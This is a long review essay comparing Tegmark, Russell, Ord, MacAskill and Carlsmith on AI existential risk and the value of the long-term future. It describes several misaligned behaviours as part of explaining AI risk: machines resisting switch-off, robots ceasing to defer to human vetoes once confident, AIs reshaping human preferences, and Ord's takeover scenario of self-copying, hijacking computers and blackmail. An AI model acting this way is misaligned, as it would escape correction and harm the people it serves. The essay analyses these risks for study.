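| Scenario | What happens | Do humans remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Property rights keep the peace between humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences | Yes |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI enforces strict rules, and most people approve | Yes |
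| Egalitarian utopia | People abolish property and everyone has a guaranteed income | Yes |
| Gatekeeper | An AI prevents anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes little | Yes |
| Protector god | A hidden AI makes people happier but lets them feel in control | Yes |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use its inventions for good or ill | Yes |
| Conquerors | AI kills everyone | No |
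| Descendants | Machines replace humans gently, and humans regard them as worthy children | No |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | Some |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans certain AI research | Yes |
| Reversion | People go back to a pre-technological society, like the Amish | Yes |
| Self-destruction | Humanity kills itself by other means before building superintelligence | No |

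Humanity could still use AI to destroy itself. Tegmark imagines a superpower that builds billions of tiny drones to kill anyone not wearing its identity tag. A rival builds similar drones that recognize a different tag. If war breaks out by accident, everybody dies, because nobody wears both tags.

Tegmark's friends did not agree on which scenario was best, perhaps partly because the ranking depends on what one thinks is at stake. In Descendants, every human receives an "adorable robotic child" who adopts their values, while a worldwide one-child policy slowly phases humans out. Nobody dies early, so someone who cares only about people now alive might object to little except the limit on having children. Someone who values humankind would prefer Reversion, where humans give up technology but carry on. Without technology, however, they will never settle other galaxies, so someone who cares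 about the cosmic future would prefer Descendants, provided the machines are conscious.

Tegmark calls his Conquerors and Descendants scenarios "remarkably similar in the grand scheme of things", since over billions of years they differ only in how the last humans fare. That difference matters to those humans, who are killed in the first scenario and live out happy lives in the second. He also warns that the robot children in Descendants might be pretending, and might start making paperclips once their parents had died content. Most parents would mind this a great deal, but a strict person-affecting view gives no reason to, because the deception harms nobody who exists at the time.

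The Zookeeper scenario could even come from a well-meant instruction. If designers told an AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy, it might house them in a "happiness factory" with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and use the rest of the Earth for something else. This outcome would be bad in a way that the number of lives saved does not measure.

### The physics of the next billion years

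In the chapter "Our Cosmic Endowment", Tegmark asks what the laws of physics allow life to do. If the 13.8 billion years of cosmic history took one week, the ten thousand years his twelve scenarios cover would pass in less than half a second. He thinks the distant future is in some ways easier to analyze than the near future, because an ambitious civilization would eventually reach limits that physicists can already calculate.

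Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*² gives the energy in any piece of matter, and stars release very little of it. A Dyson sphere, a shell of machinery or habitats around the Sun, could collect nearly all the Sun's light but would capture only about 0.08% of the energy in the Sun's mass before the Sun began to die. Matter falling into a rapidly spinning black hole could release up to 42% of its energy.

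The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, about 10³⁶ times as many as the computer Tegmark was typing on. If a brain used energy a quadrillion times more efficiently, the energy in a grain of sugar could power a simulation of every human life so far. Tegmark estimates that all the matter within reach could support more than 10⁶⁹ lives, a hundred billion times Bostrom's figure.

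The expansion of space limits how much matter a civilization could reach. Distant galaxies are moving away faster and faster, so travellers could never catch up with those that are already too far away. We can see about 200 billion galaxies, but Tegmark calculates that even travellers moving at the speed of light could settle at most ten billion.

Superintelligence would make the journey much easier because a spacecraft wouldn't need to carry people. A laser could push a small robot to another star, where it would build an antenna, receive instructions from home and construct new lasers. If each trip of ten light-years took twenty years, and building the next lasers took another ten, the settled region would grow at a third of the speed of light. The machines could then grow humans from transmitted DNA, but Tegmark notes that this would happen only if people had succeeded in giving them that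 goal.

SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0* calls this chapter the book's most speculative and most technical. Both descriptions are fair, because the limits it describes rest on known physics, but nobody knows whether any civilization would come close to them. Much of the chapter has nothing to do with making AI safe. For example, Tegmark explains how the center of a galactic empire could keep a distant solar system obedient by placing a burnt-out star nearby and threatening to make it explode.

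### Would an empty universe be meaningless?

Tegmark argues for Bostrom's assumption that the observable universe contains no other civilizations, while admitting that most people disagree. He considers the distance in meters to our nearest neighbors, written as a 1 followed by some number of zeros. With fewer than about 21 zeros, they would be so close that we would probably have noticed them, and with more than 26, they would be outside the observable universe. Since nobody knows how rare intelligent life is, he thinks the number of zeros could as easily be 50 or 100, and is unlikely to fall in the narrow range between 21 and 26.

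The chance of having neighbors in the observable universe depends heavily on where the range stops. If every whole number from 21 to 100 is equally likely, the chance is 6 in 80, or 7.5%. If the range stops at 30, it is 60%. Tegmark has better support for his more cautious conclusion that we might be alone, and so shouldn't rely on anyone else to carry on if we die out.

Max Tegmark believes that only conscious beings give the universe meaning, and that galaxies are beautiful because somebody sees them. In *Our Next Billion Years*, an excerpt from his book *Life 3.0* that *Discover* magazine published in October 2017, he says that a universe that had never awoken would be "merely a gigantic waste of space". He wants the first goal for the future to be preserving consciousness, whether biological or artificial.

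Nothing can be good *for* anyone if nobody has experiences. But that doesn't show that ten billion conscious galaxies are better than one conscious planet, since one is enough to keep the universe from being empty. It also doesn't show that the conscious beings should be human, because conscious machines that had killed us all would satisfy the first goal on Tegmark's list.

The claim affects one choice in AI design. Some people might build only unconscious machines, so that no machine could suffer while serving them. Tegmark calls this a risky gamble, because if such a machine escaped and killed everyone, the result would arguably be "the worst scenario imaginable", a universe without any experience. But Good thought that a world full of misery would be worse, and he seems right.

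For a reader who cares only about people now alive, the escape would be equally bad whether or not the machine was conscious. Unconscious machines then seem the better choice because they can't suffer. This is the clearest case in which Tegmark's cosmic concern would change his advice to AI developers.

### Does the safety advice need the stars?

Tegmark ends his chapter on the cosmos by favoring embracing technology, with "caution, foresight and careful planning". He argues that if people stop improving their technology, something will eventually kill them, perhaps an asteroid, a supervolcano or the aging Sun. This argument depends on a very long view, because few of these dangers are likely to strike anyone now alive. They therefore give people today little reason to accept a serious risk from AI.

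Tegmark mentions other reasons for people alive today to want new technology, including lives longer than a century and free of disease and poverty. He separately argues against giving technology up because, like Vinge, he thinks competition would defeat a ban unless a worldwide totalitarian state enforced it. He cites Britain's defeat of China in the First Opium War as an example. This argument is political and does not depend on humanity's future in space.

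Max Tegmark's advice on AI safety in *Life 3.0* comes mostly in the epilogue, where he explains how he helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Since learning about the nuclear arms race at fourteen, he had worried that the power of technology was growing faster than people's wisdom in using it. After a visit to the Science Museum in London, he wept in a pedestrian tunnel at the thought that humans might be making themselves obsolete. At its conference in Puerto Rico, the institute tried to move AI researchers "from worrying to working" by getting them to agree on safety projects they could start at once.

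Before the chapter about the cosmos, Tegmark argues that a superintelligence could take over the Earth and kill everyone, citing as support that humans have driven eight of eleven elephant species extinct. That danger is enough reason to fund research on control, even without the cosmic argument. He also asks readers to decide for themselves whether they want life to spread through space, as one of seven such questions, and someone who answers no can still want the research.

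The cosmic chapter can also be presented without the danger. The *Discover* excerpt describes superintelligence almost entirely as a way to reach other galaxies. Readers learn that people must give the machines the right goals if they want humans brought along, but not that machines with the wrong goals might kill people.

### How much should distant lives count?

Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics in Gothenburg, addressed the value of the future more directly in *Here Be Dragons* (2016). Bergström (2016) explains in his review that the dragons are existential risks that scientific progress may cause or help to prevent. Häggström's more general point, which does not depend on how large the future could be, is that scientists and funders should ask whether research will do good or harm. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, agreed in his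 review. He recalled that when British funding agencies began to judge research by its impact, their representatives could not tell an audience at Oxford whether the impact had to be positive.

The blog Debunking Denialism reviewed the book in a long and mostly hostile series. One part, *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), asks whether abortion and masturbation would be worse than genocide if preventing billions of future people from existing counted as a harm. The question is awkward for anyone who thinks a possible life matters as much as an actual one, but not for someone who values the continuation of humankind, which doesn't depend on whether any particular child is born. The same review asks whether a tiny or unknown probability of an enormous loss could make almost anything a global research priority, the difficulty Bostrom had raised in *Pascal's Mugging*.

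In its concluding part (2017), the blog calls Häggström far too credulous about beliefs common among people who study existential risk, but it praises his treatment of discounting. Economists often discount future benefits by a fixed percentage a year. At 3%, a life saved a thousand years from now counts for about one seven-trillionth of a life saved today, and even 10⁵⁸ lives ten thousand years away count for far less than one present life. Anyone who applies such a rate to lives as well as money can therefore ignore the cosmic endowment, however large, but would still count most of the benefit of preventing a disaster in the next twenty years.

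### The books compared

| Book | Stake it puts first | Place of the cosmic future | What would change without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrat | The end of the human era | None in the chapter on Good | Nothing in his warning about control |
| Armstrong | Who steers the future | None in the publisher's summary | Nothing in the need to give machines the right goals |
| Häggström | Dangers to humanity from science | Part of a debate about how much future lives count | Existential risk might rank lower among research priorities, but harmful research would still be harmful |
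| Tegmark | Power over the Earth | One chapter of eight | Giving up technology would look less disastrous, and unconscious machines less risky |

Tegmark's row could be different, because *Life 3.0* has two beginnings. It opens with a story about employees of a technology company who secretly build a superintelligence and use it to get rich, first by doing online piecework and then by making films. Chapter 1 then starts again with the universe, which "has awoken and become aware of itself".

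## Russell's Human Compatible (2019): an argument from human preferences

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, joined Tegmark in warning about superintelligence in 2014. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) recalls a talk he had given a few months earlier at a London art gallery, where he offered five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity. Everyone might die, everyone might live forever, people might conquer the universe with faster-than-light travel, aliens might visit, or people might invent superintelligent AI. He picked AI because it could help people avoid dying out, live forever and conquer the universe. Although conquering the universe was on his list, his argument about the danger of AI concerns what human beings want and whether they will stay in charge.

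### The gorilla problem

Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" once machines are much more intelligent than they are. The ancestors of modern gorillas also produced the line that led to humans, around ten million years ago, and Russell writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Bostrom had made the same comparison in his preface.

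The argument is that people control gorillas and other species because people are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than people could control them. This supports a fear of disempowerment more directly than a fear of extinction, since gorillas are still alive. But a species that survives only as long as another allows it can also die out if the other wants its land. The argument would be just as strong if nothing existed beyond the Earth.

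The gorilla comparison doesn't show that the machines would have goals that are bad for people. Also, the gorillas' ancestors produced humans by accident, whereas people will design the machines. Russell's hopes depend on that difference. He thinks that if a superintelligence arrived from outer space as a finished black box, the chance of controlling it would be roughly zero.

Russell considers the alternative of not building such machines and rejects it. Like Vinge, he doubts that a ban could work, but he puts more weight on money and on the nature of the research. Human-level AI would be worth so much that companies and governments will keep pursuing it. A ban would also be hard to define, because progress comes from people solving mathematical problems on whiteboards, and nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid. He admits that, like most AI researchers, he recoils at the thought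 of a ban.

### The King Midas problem

Russell warns that people may give a machine an objective that leaves out something they care about. He calls this the "King Midas problem", after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and starved because that included his food. Russell credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with identifying the issue by 1960.

In one of Russell's examples, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system reads the medical literature within hours and proposes millions of compounds. It then gives every living person several kinds of tumor, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds. In another example, people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic but don't mention oxygen, and the chemical reaction it uses consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

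Such a machine would have a reason to stop people switching it off, as Bostrom had argued. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Adding a rule against disabling the switch wouldn't help much, because the machine could obey the rule and still keep people away from the switch, for example by surrounding it with a moat full of piranhas.

The Midas problem explains why machines built by well-meaning people might do terrible things, which the gorilla comparison does not. The examples are crude. A machine clever enough to cure cancer would surely know that people object to tumors, but as Bostrom had pointed out, it could know this without caring. Russell proposes building machines that treat people's objections as evidence of what the machines are supposed to do.

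### Three principles

Russell sets out three principles for the people who design AI:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is its ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person cares about, "arbitrarily far into the future". He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a possible future life in enough detail to experience it, and then choosing between them. Because preferences extend so far, the films would have to continue after the viewer's death.

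The machine learns human preferences without adopting them as its own. A robot that watches Russell's morning routine should learn that he wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. It also doesn't need a single correct set of values, since it could in principle learn a separate model of preferences for each of eight billion people.

Russell calls the resulting situation an assistance game. A person has preferences, and a robot tries to satisfy them without knowing exactly what they are. In his simplest example, Harriet values paperclips at 45 cents and staples at 55 cents. She makes two items, and then Robbie the robot makes many more. Without Robbie, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But Robbie would take that as a sign that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth $49.50. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 10 cents less, but Robbie makes 50 of each,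 worth $50. She therefore does better overall by making a choice that teaches him what she wants.

### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

The best-known result about these games comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two others. In the version in his book, Robbie is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Harriet. He is unsure of its value to her, *U*, which is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. He can book it now, switch himself off, or explain the plan and give Harriet a chance to switch him off.

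| Robbie's choice | If she would dislike the hotel (40% chance, average value −20) | If she would like it (60% chance, average value +30) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book now | −20 | +30 | +10 |
| Switch himself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for Harriet | 0 | +30 | +18 |

Waiting is best because Harriet stops the plan exactly when it would be bad for her. In general, if a robot acts alone, the average result is E[*U*], where *U* is the value of its plan. If it lets an informed person veto the plan, the average result is E[max(*U*, 0)], because the person stops the plan whenever *U* is negative, and a stopped plan has a value of zero. Since max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than *U*, its average can't be smaller either.

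The size of the stakes doesn't change this result. If every number in the table were a trillion times larger, waiting would still be worth more than acting, in the same ratio of 18 to 10. If asking Harriet takes a little of her time, larger stakes give Robbie more reason to ask. The case for leaving the switch alone therefore holds without a cosmic future, though adding one could strengthen it.

The argument assumes that Robbie cares only about what is good for Harriet, and that she knows whether the plan is good and chooses accordingly. It also assumes that the switch works and that nothing bad happens while he waits.

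### When the robot stops asking

Suppose Harriet makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, however good or bad the hotel is. Waiting for her is then worth 18 − 26*q*, which falls below 10, the value of acting without waiting, once *q* exceeds about 31%. Russell accepts this consequence and thinks it is often right, since a self-driving car, for example, shouldn't let a two-year-old switch it off on the freeway.

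*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of robot beliefs and human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The paper calls the original assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic.

The toddler example is less comforting when the machine is a superintelligence, because it might regard every adult the way the car regards the toddler. The more its plans exceed human understanding, the less able people are to make an informed veto. If it concluded that people judged its plans little better than chance, it would, by this calculation, go ahead without them.

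The protection also disappears if Robbie becomes certain. If he knows that the hotel is worth +10 to Harriet, waiting and acting are both worth 10, so he will act without asking if asking has even a slight disadvantage. The same is true if he is sure only that the plan isn't bad. Russell says this does no harm if Robbie is right, because Harriet would never want to stop him.

But Robbie may become certain of the wrong answer. If he assumes from the start that Harriet values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents, when she really values them at 12, he will end up sure that the answer is 25, however long he watches her. Similarly, a robot with a long list of climate concerns that omits the color of the sky might turn the sky orange to improve the things on the list. Russell's remedy is for the robot never to rule out a possible preference in advance, even one that nobody has thought of. In 2019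 he knew of no working robot that could do this.

The website Arbital discusses a related objection, the "problem of fully updated deference". *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites that discussion, along with a 2018 paper by Carey on how machines of this kind might resist correction. A robot that has learned all it expects to learn from people has no further reason to consult them, even if some doubt remains. The off-switch result therefore shows that one kind of uncertainty gives a robot a reason to accept human control, but not that this reason will last.

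### What the benefits are worth

Russell estimates the benefits of AI without relying on the settlement of other galaxies. His goal is to give everyone on Earth the living standard of someone at the 88th percentile in the United States. He calls this far more prosaic than much longer lives and faster-than-light travel, which he describes as staples of science fiction that are not yet the driving force for progress in AI.

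This would raise the world's yearly output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion. With future income discounted at 5% a year, an extra $674 trillion annually is worth about $13,500 trillion today (674 ÷ 0.05). Russell calls this a very crude, ballpark figure. The estimate assumes the whole gain arrives at once and lasts.

At that discount rate, the first 95 years account for 99% of the total, so the estimate is almost entirely about people now alive and their near descendants. It doesn't require creating any extra people. Russell thinks a prize this large makes the momentum behind AI research overwhelming, so he looks for a safe way to build AI instead of a way to stop.

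### People who don't exist yet

Under the first principle, a machine is beneficial if it gives humans what they prefer. It puts no value on its own well-being, and it values animals only as far as people care about them. Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ emulated minds would therefore add nothing to the machine's objective unless people wanted them to exist or the emulations counted as human. Neither the argument for the danger nor the argument for designing machines this way depends on the number of future lives.

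But the first principle doesn't say which humans count. Russell acknowledges this when he introduces the principle, and says that the "possibly vast number of people not yet born" may be the most important complication. In his chapter on complications, he says machines should follow "the current preferences of current humans". He means that machines should adapt as people change, rather than keep serving designers who may be long dead. Taken literally, though, the phrase gives future people no weight of their own until they are born, when it may be too late to reverse a decision that harms them.

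Future people could still matter because present people care about them. Russell models altruism by adding a fraction of Bob's well-being to Alice's own, and he calls that fraction a caring factor. Suppose Alice cares about each future person only a trillionth as much as she cares about herself. With 10¹⁶ future people, Bostrom's lowest estimate, her concern for them would outweigh her concern for herself ten thousand times over, and the cosmic future would dominate the machine's plans.

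Most people's concern for future people probably doesn't grow in proportion to their number. Someone may care deeply about her grandchildren and about humanity continuing without caring twice as much when the number of future people doubles. So on Russell's theory, how much the cosmic future matters depends partly on a fact about human psychology, which the machine would have to discover.

Russell is attracted to a form of utilitarianism, associated with the economist John Harsanyi, that adds up everyone's preferences with equal weight. Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed population, for which the choice with the highest total also has the highest average. The two choices can differ when the number of people who will exist is also being decided. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick concluded in 1874 that the population should grow until total happiness reached its maximum.

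Parfit pointed out that for any population of very happy people, utilitarian principles favor one twice as large in which everyone is slightly less happy. Suppose a billion people have a happiness level of 100, and each round doubles the population while lowering happiness by a tenth. Total happiness rises by 80% each round. After 44 rounds there are more than 10²² people, each with a happiness of just under 1. Bostrom's supercluster could hold that many people, though the Earth never could. Parfit called the result the Repugnant Conclusion, that the best world is one with a vast population whose lives are barely worth living.

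Russell doesn't claim to have a solution. He suspects that some fundamental axioms are missing, and he wants people to find them before machines have to act on the answer. For instance, a machine that advises on climate change might recommend policies that reduce the population. He says that if larger populations are better, and if people centuries from now matter significantly, humanity will need to work much harder on moving beyond Earth. Settling space is therefore a possible consequence of an unsettled moral question, and Russell doesn't use it as a reason to fear AI.

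Leaving the machine uncertain about population ethics wouldn't solve this. The off-switch result relies on a person who knows whether a plan is good, and nobody knows how many future people there should be. The unborn also can't veto a plan that is bad for them, the way Harriet can.

### If people wanted machines to replace them

Russell says that giving up the future to machines seems to be "the worst possible response" to the danger. He quotes Moravec's vision of "unhuman superminds", whose concerns are as far above ours as ours are above those of bacteria, and says this vision seems mistaken. Like Tegmark, he thinks a future without conscious beings would be worthless, and he adds that those beings' experience must matter to us.

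That is a good objection to unfeeling successors, but a much weaker one to conscious machines that people had come to love, like the robot children in Tegmark's Descendants scenario. Russell doesn't directly say what his machines should do if people wanted such successors. But his principles imply that if everyone, fully informed, preferred that outcome, a machine whose only objective was to satisfy human preferences would have a reason to help bring it about. The first principle protects human survival only to the extent that people want to survive.

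If only a small minority wanted this, equal weighting would normally favor the majority who wanted humankind to continue, though it might not if the minority's preferences were far stronger. Russell discusses a similar problem, the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", whose pleasures are so intense that maximizing total happiness would mean giving him everyone else's resources.

It also matters how people came to want successors. A machine can satisfy people more easily if it first changes what they want. Russell imagines a machine assigned to save energy that persuades people to have fewer and fewer children until humanity disappears. Each person would have chosen a small family, so nobody might feel cheated. He would prefer machines to leave such changes to processes that people accept and that don't push them in a chosen direction, such as travel, debate and quiet reflection.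 But he concedes that any useful robot is likely to change people's preferences somewhat, so it could be very hard to tell whether people had freely chosen to be the last generation.

### Comfort without control

Russell also worries about a gentler loss, in which people could stop learning how to run their civilization once machines can do it for them. Civilization has survived only because each generation learned from the last. He estimates that the more than a hundred billion people who have lived spent about a trillion years learning and teaching. If people stopped, he thinks they would be like passengers on a cruise that never ends. They would be alive and perhaps content, but they would no longer understand or control the world they lived in.

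Russell thinks well-designed machines might refuse to take over so much, because they would know that people value autonomy. But "we myopic, lazy humans may disagree" and overrule them. His remedy is a cultural movement towards independence and ability, which he describes as "human preference engineering on a global scale". This seems to conflict with his theory that machines should serve the preferences people already have, and a few pages earlier he urged extreme caution about such engineering. He could reply that people's deeper preferences differ from their daily choices, as when someone wants to be fit but stays on the sofa. Even so, he seems more committed to human autonomy than his first principle requires.

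Russell has continued to warn about human survival and control of AI. He adapted a chapter of the book into a magazine article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, and has signed several open letters. A German news report of June 2026, *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* ("AI expert Russell warns of the extinction of humanity"), reports his view that humanity is losing control of the technology.

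## Humanity's long-term potential in The Precipice and What We Owe the Future

Russell suspected that people not yet born might be the most important complication in deciding what machines should do, and he left the problem unsolved. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had earlier worked on global poverty, made them central to *The Precipice* (2020). He included "the trillions to come" in his dedication and wrote that humanity might have trillions of years to explore billions of worlds. He also gave reasons for protecting humanity that don't depend on this long future.

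### What Ord means by potential

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview about *The Precipice*, he described this potential as the set of all futures that people could still bring about. Its value is that of the best futures they could realistically reach. Extinction reduces the set to a single future with no human choices in it. Ord says almost all of the potential would also be lost if civilization collapsed and never recovered, or if humanity fell into a dystopia it could not escape.

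"Humanity" has a broad meaning here. The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that he doesn't mean to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*. In the interview he spoke of "humanity or our rightful heirs". Digital beings could be such heirs if they were able to achieve one of the best futures open to us, but not if they had very little value. Ord avoided Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" because he didn't want to count another intelligent species that evolved on Earth after humans died out.

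As under Bostrom's definition, a takeover by machines that went on to flourish might therefore not be an existential catastrophe, even if the machines killed everyone. Ord may have meant the word "rightful" to exclude such heirs, since he said that humanity should change into something else only if people deliberately chose it.

### The one-in-ten estimate

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. More than half of that came from unaligned AI, which he put at one in ten. He gave engineered pandemics one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change one in a thousand each. These were his personal judgments at the time, and he called the case for AI risk the most speculative case for a major risk in the book.

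*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a 2020 forum post, reports Ord's warning that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that means a range of about 3% to 30%. The post describes even this range as surprisingly narrow. It also says that the meaning of "unaligned AI" is unclear. The estimate might cover only machines that seize control for themselves, or it might also include machines that faithfully serve a malicious owner.

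Another gap, more important for people alive today, is that the estimate doesn't separate catastrophes that would kill people from those that wouldn't, so 10% of the world's population isn't the expected number of deaths.

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gave no new figures and said that none of the old ones had moved very far. He said the leading AI systems had changed from game-playing agents to language models, so the scenario in his book no longer applied directly, though he expected people to build agents out of language models, as companies have since done. These models had been trained on so much human writing that they no longer lacked information about ethics, and the difficulty was making them care about it. Competition between the world's largest companies had made the situation worse, while new attention from governments had improved it.

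### Five reasons to care

The EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* lists Ord's five "moral foundations": the future, the present, the past, civilizational virtues and cosmic significance. Ord said in an interview that any one of them would be enough. His section on AI is a good place to check that claim.

The forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces that section. Like Bostrom and Russell, Ord argues that people could lose control of their future to a more intelligent machine that resisted being switched off. In his example of a takeover, the machine could scatter thousands of copies of itself across the internet, hijack millions of insecure computers, steal money, and then pay or blackmail people to act for it.

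Ord adds that this "needn't involve the extinction of humanity", but could still be an existential catastrophe because people would have permanently lost control of the future. That sentence is missing from the abridged extract in Nautilus, *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). The extract also doesn't mention future generations or other worlds, yet its argument that machines might seize control is just as convincing. The argument still needs a reason why that would be bad, and the five foundations vary widely in how well they provide one.

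Ord calls concern for the present the most obvious reason to prevent a catastrophe, which would cut short the lives of everyone alive at the time and end everything they cared about. This reason alone could support the argument of the AI section if the takeover were deadly. If people survived in comfort, it would matter only to the extent that they minded losing control.

Concern for the future moves Ord the most, and it applies to both extinction and loss of control. He rejects the idea that later lives matter less just because they are later, since a discount of 1% a year would make an older brother matter more than a younger one. But he had always found arguments that multiply a tiny chance of extinction by 10³⁰ future people "a bit like a trick", though he couldn't say which step was wrong.

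**The past.** Each generation inherits tools, knowledge and institutions from earlier ones and can't repay the dead directly. Ord, borrowing an idea from Edmund Burke, suggests that we repay them by passing the inheritance on. If we didn't, we would be the first of 10,000 generations to fail to do so. For a reader who feels the debt, this argument could also be enough to support the AI section by itself, and it requires only that there be a next generation. But Moravec would have said that machines could inherit too, and the argument doesn't establish how much people today should give up to honor the dead.

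One of Ord's foundations for concern about existential risk in *The Precipice* is civilizational virtue. He compares humanity to an adolescent who is strong enough to get into trouble but too impatient to think about the rest of his life. If our species can expect to last a million years, looking two elections ahead is like a person planning only the next few hours. This argument can't support the book's section on AI by itself, because a risk is imprudent only if there is something to lose, and one of the other foundations has to establish what that is.

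Humanity's survival may have cosmic significance because ours may be the only intelligent life in the universe. That is a good reason to deflect an asteroid but a poor reason to fear AI, since a machine that took over would itself be intelligent. If it were also conscious, the universe would still contain a mind. Cosmic significance is therefore the weakest of Ord's reasons for protecting humanity when applied to AI, the risk he considers largest.

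### Why an AI takeover might not end civilization

William MacAskill founded the effective altruism movement with Ord and others. The movement aims to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. His *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argued for longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, about a million years, and its population stays at its current size, about 80 trillion people are still to come.

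MacAskill discussed engineered pandemics in a chapter on extinction but AI in a chapter on "value lock-in". Some AI takeovers would leave humans alive. Even one that killed everyone would differ from an equally deadly pandemic, because the machines would carry on a civilization of their own. MacAskill then asked how good that civilization would be. His classification makes sense only from a very long view, since most people would think the main thing about either event was the death of everyone they know.

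Lock-in means civilization enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. MacAskill's historical example was ancient China, where many schools of thought competed until the Han dynasty favored Confucianism, which then remained influential for about two thousand years. Human rulers die and their successors change things, but *Beyond Existential Risk* explains why artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove this limit. A digital system told to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places, and compare itself with the original to make sure its goals hadn't shifted. A dictator might need to hold power for only ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and build AGI before the twenty years ran out.

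MacAskill thought any values locked in today would probably include serious mistakes, as the values of every earlier age did. He wanted people to keep their options open and go on arguing about morality before anyone made a permanent choice.

The worry about lock-in depends on the long future much more than the fear of extinction does. Suppose the rulers of ancient Rome had been able to lock in their values, including slavery. Free Romans would have noticed little difference, and most of the people they enslaved would have died in slavery anyway. Nearly all the loss would have fallen on people born later. For someone who is forty today, a bad regime that lasts sixty years is no better than one that lasts sixty million. Permanence distinguishes lock-in from ordinary bad government, and it matters only to someone who cares about later generations.

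That concern doesn't depend on what happens in other galaxies, since a thousand years of slavery on one planet is bad enough. The Global Priorities Project pointed out in 2014 that it also doesn't require believing that more lives are better. But ranking a mild lock-in alongside the death of everyone now alive requires giving a great deal of weight to future people.

### Carlsmith and the loss of power

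Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, centered his argument on loss of control. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, drafted in 2021 and released more widely in 2022, breaks the danger into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. All six concern the period up to 2070.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
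| Developers can afford to make AI that plans well and understands how power works | 65% |
| People have strong reasons to use it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that still looks attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

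Multiplied together, Carlsmith's probabilities come to about 5%. This result is very sensitive to the inputs, and changing both 40% figures to 80% would bring it to about 20%. By May 2022, he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Only the last step requires a judgment about the value of the long-term future. A reader who has no view on this can stop one step earlier, with a 5.4% chance that humanity permanently loses power by 2070. Carlsmith assigned the last step 95%, so he thought the judgment was fairly easy, but he left a little room for a future without humans in charge to turn out well.

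Carlsmith's 5.4% figure is for a scenario in which people lose power, but his six steps don't include an estimate of how many would die. A calculation based on lives saved would need one.

### Is longtermism needed?

Between 2021 and 2023, several people who shared these worries argued that one could take them seriously without accepting longtermism. Carl Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made what the 80,000 Hours podcast called the common-sense case in October 2021. According to the podcast's summary, if the US government will pay $4 million to save one American, saving all 330 million is worth about $1,300 trillion. Reducing Ord's one-in-six risk by one percent of its size is then worth $2.2 trillion.

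The calculation treats every existential catastrophe as if it killed everyone, although Ord's one-in-six estimate includes dystopias that people survive. It also covers a century, and most Americans now alive will die of other causes before it ends. But even if the true figure were a hundred times smaller, it would still justify spending $22 billion.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, went further in a February 2022 post, *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*. He argued that if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in our lifetimes, and engineered pandemics at least a 0.1% chance, those odds justify most of what effective altruists want people to do. In his view, discussing future generations only distracts newcomers.

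A large risk is a good reason to look for ways to reduce it, but its size doesn't determine how much reducing it would cost. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, a program that removed a tenth of the danger would save 8.2 million lives in expectation. At the $4,500 a life mentioned earlier, bed nets could save as many for about $37 billion, so the program would be the better use of money only if it cost less.

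People still make the argument from present lives. In 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he wasn't sure how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasoned that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, counting only people now alive.

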